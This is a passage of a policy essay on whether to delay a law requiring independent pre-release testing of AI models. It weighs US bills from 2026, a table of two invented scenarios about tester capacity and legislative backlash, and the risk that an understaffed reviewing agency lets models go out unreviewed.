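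Overconfidence weakens both arguments, because an official can be too sure that a rule is worth imposing or that the public will destroy it. The national security officials were especially prone to believing false statements. If regulators are similar, one who is 90% certain that Congress will repeal a rule may be right only a little more than half the time. Regulators therefore have reason to write their forecasts down, let outsiders challenge them and compare them with what happens. The problem also seems treatable, since two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

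### Mandatory outside testing under two sets of facts

Several American legislators want outsiders to examine AI models before release. A bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, 2026, would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and generally to follow its recommendations (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*). The FRONTIER Act would require developers to undergo review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats, who take control of Congress in January, are also preparing proposals that would require independent testing (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

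Suppose a law requires an independent organisation to test every highly capable model before release. Developers release about thirty such models a year, and each testing organisation can test four. Three months before the law takes effect, the developers ask for a year's delay. The table gives two invented sets of facts.

| Criterion | Facts that favour delay | Facts that favour starting on time |
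|---|---|---|
| Measured rejection | A majority in both chambers has publicly pledged to repeal the law if it halts most releases | Four developers object, but few legislators support them |
| Self-defeating enforcement | Three organisations can test 12 of the 30 models, so most releases would halt | Nine organisations can test 36 models |
| Harm in the interval | The less capable models add little danger, and developers can withdraw them | One developer is about to publish the weights of a model that may help people make weapons |
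| What the delay changes | Six more organisations have funding and are training staff | Nothing |
| End of the delay | A fixed date one year later | An agreement among all the major AI powers |
| Interim protection | Testing of the 12 most capable models from the original date | None |
| Public reasons | The government publishes the testers' capacity | Developers make their case in private meetings |
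| Who profits | Testers, who would earn more from an early start, confirm they are not ready | Only the developers |

On the first set of facts, Congress should postpone testing for the eighteen less capable models, but require tests of any still in use when the year ends. Otherwise, those models will never be tested. On the second set, the law should take effect on time. If developers fear that testers will leak trade secrets, the regulator can have the tests done on the developers' premises without changing the date.

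If nine organisations are ready but a majority of legislators has pledged repeal anyway, enforcing the law may be self-defeating, but delaying it for a year would not help, because the same majority would still be there. The law's supporters would probably do better to narrow it to the models that even sceptics consider dangerous. Delay would make sense only if they had a specific reason to expect the votes to change, such as an election during the year.

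In late 2026, a shortage of testers is plausible, but there is less sign of a backlash that could defeat the requirement. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate the leading systems work for the companies that build them. Gottheimer also says outside organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, although he is arguing for his own bill. On backlash, Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, sees support for third-party audits from both large developers and safety advocates. This evidence supports paying to train testers now more than it supports planning a postponement.

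The Gottheimer-Lawler bill deals with a shortage in another way, by letting a developer release its model if the government misses the review deadline. If the NSA could review only twelve of thirty models in time, the other eighteen could still be released, and nobody would need to delay the law. But opponents could then weaken the requirement without changing the law, by keeping the agency short of staff so that more and more models are released unreviewed. Congress could make that easier to notice by requiring the NSA to publish how many reviews it fails to finish.
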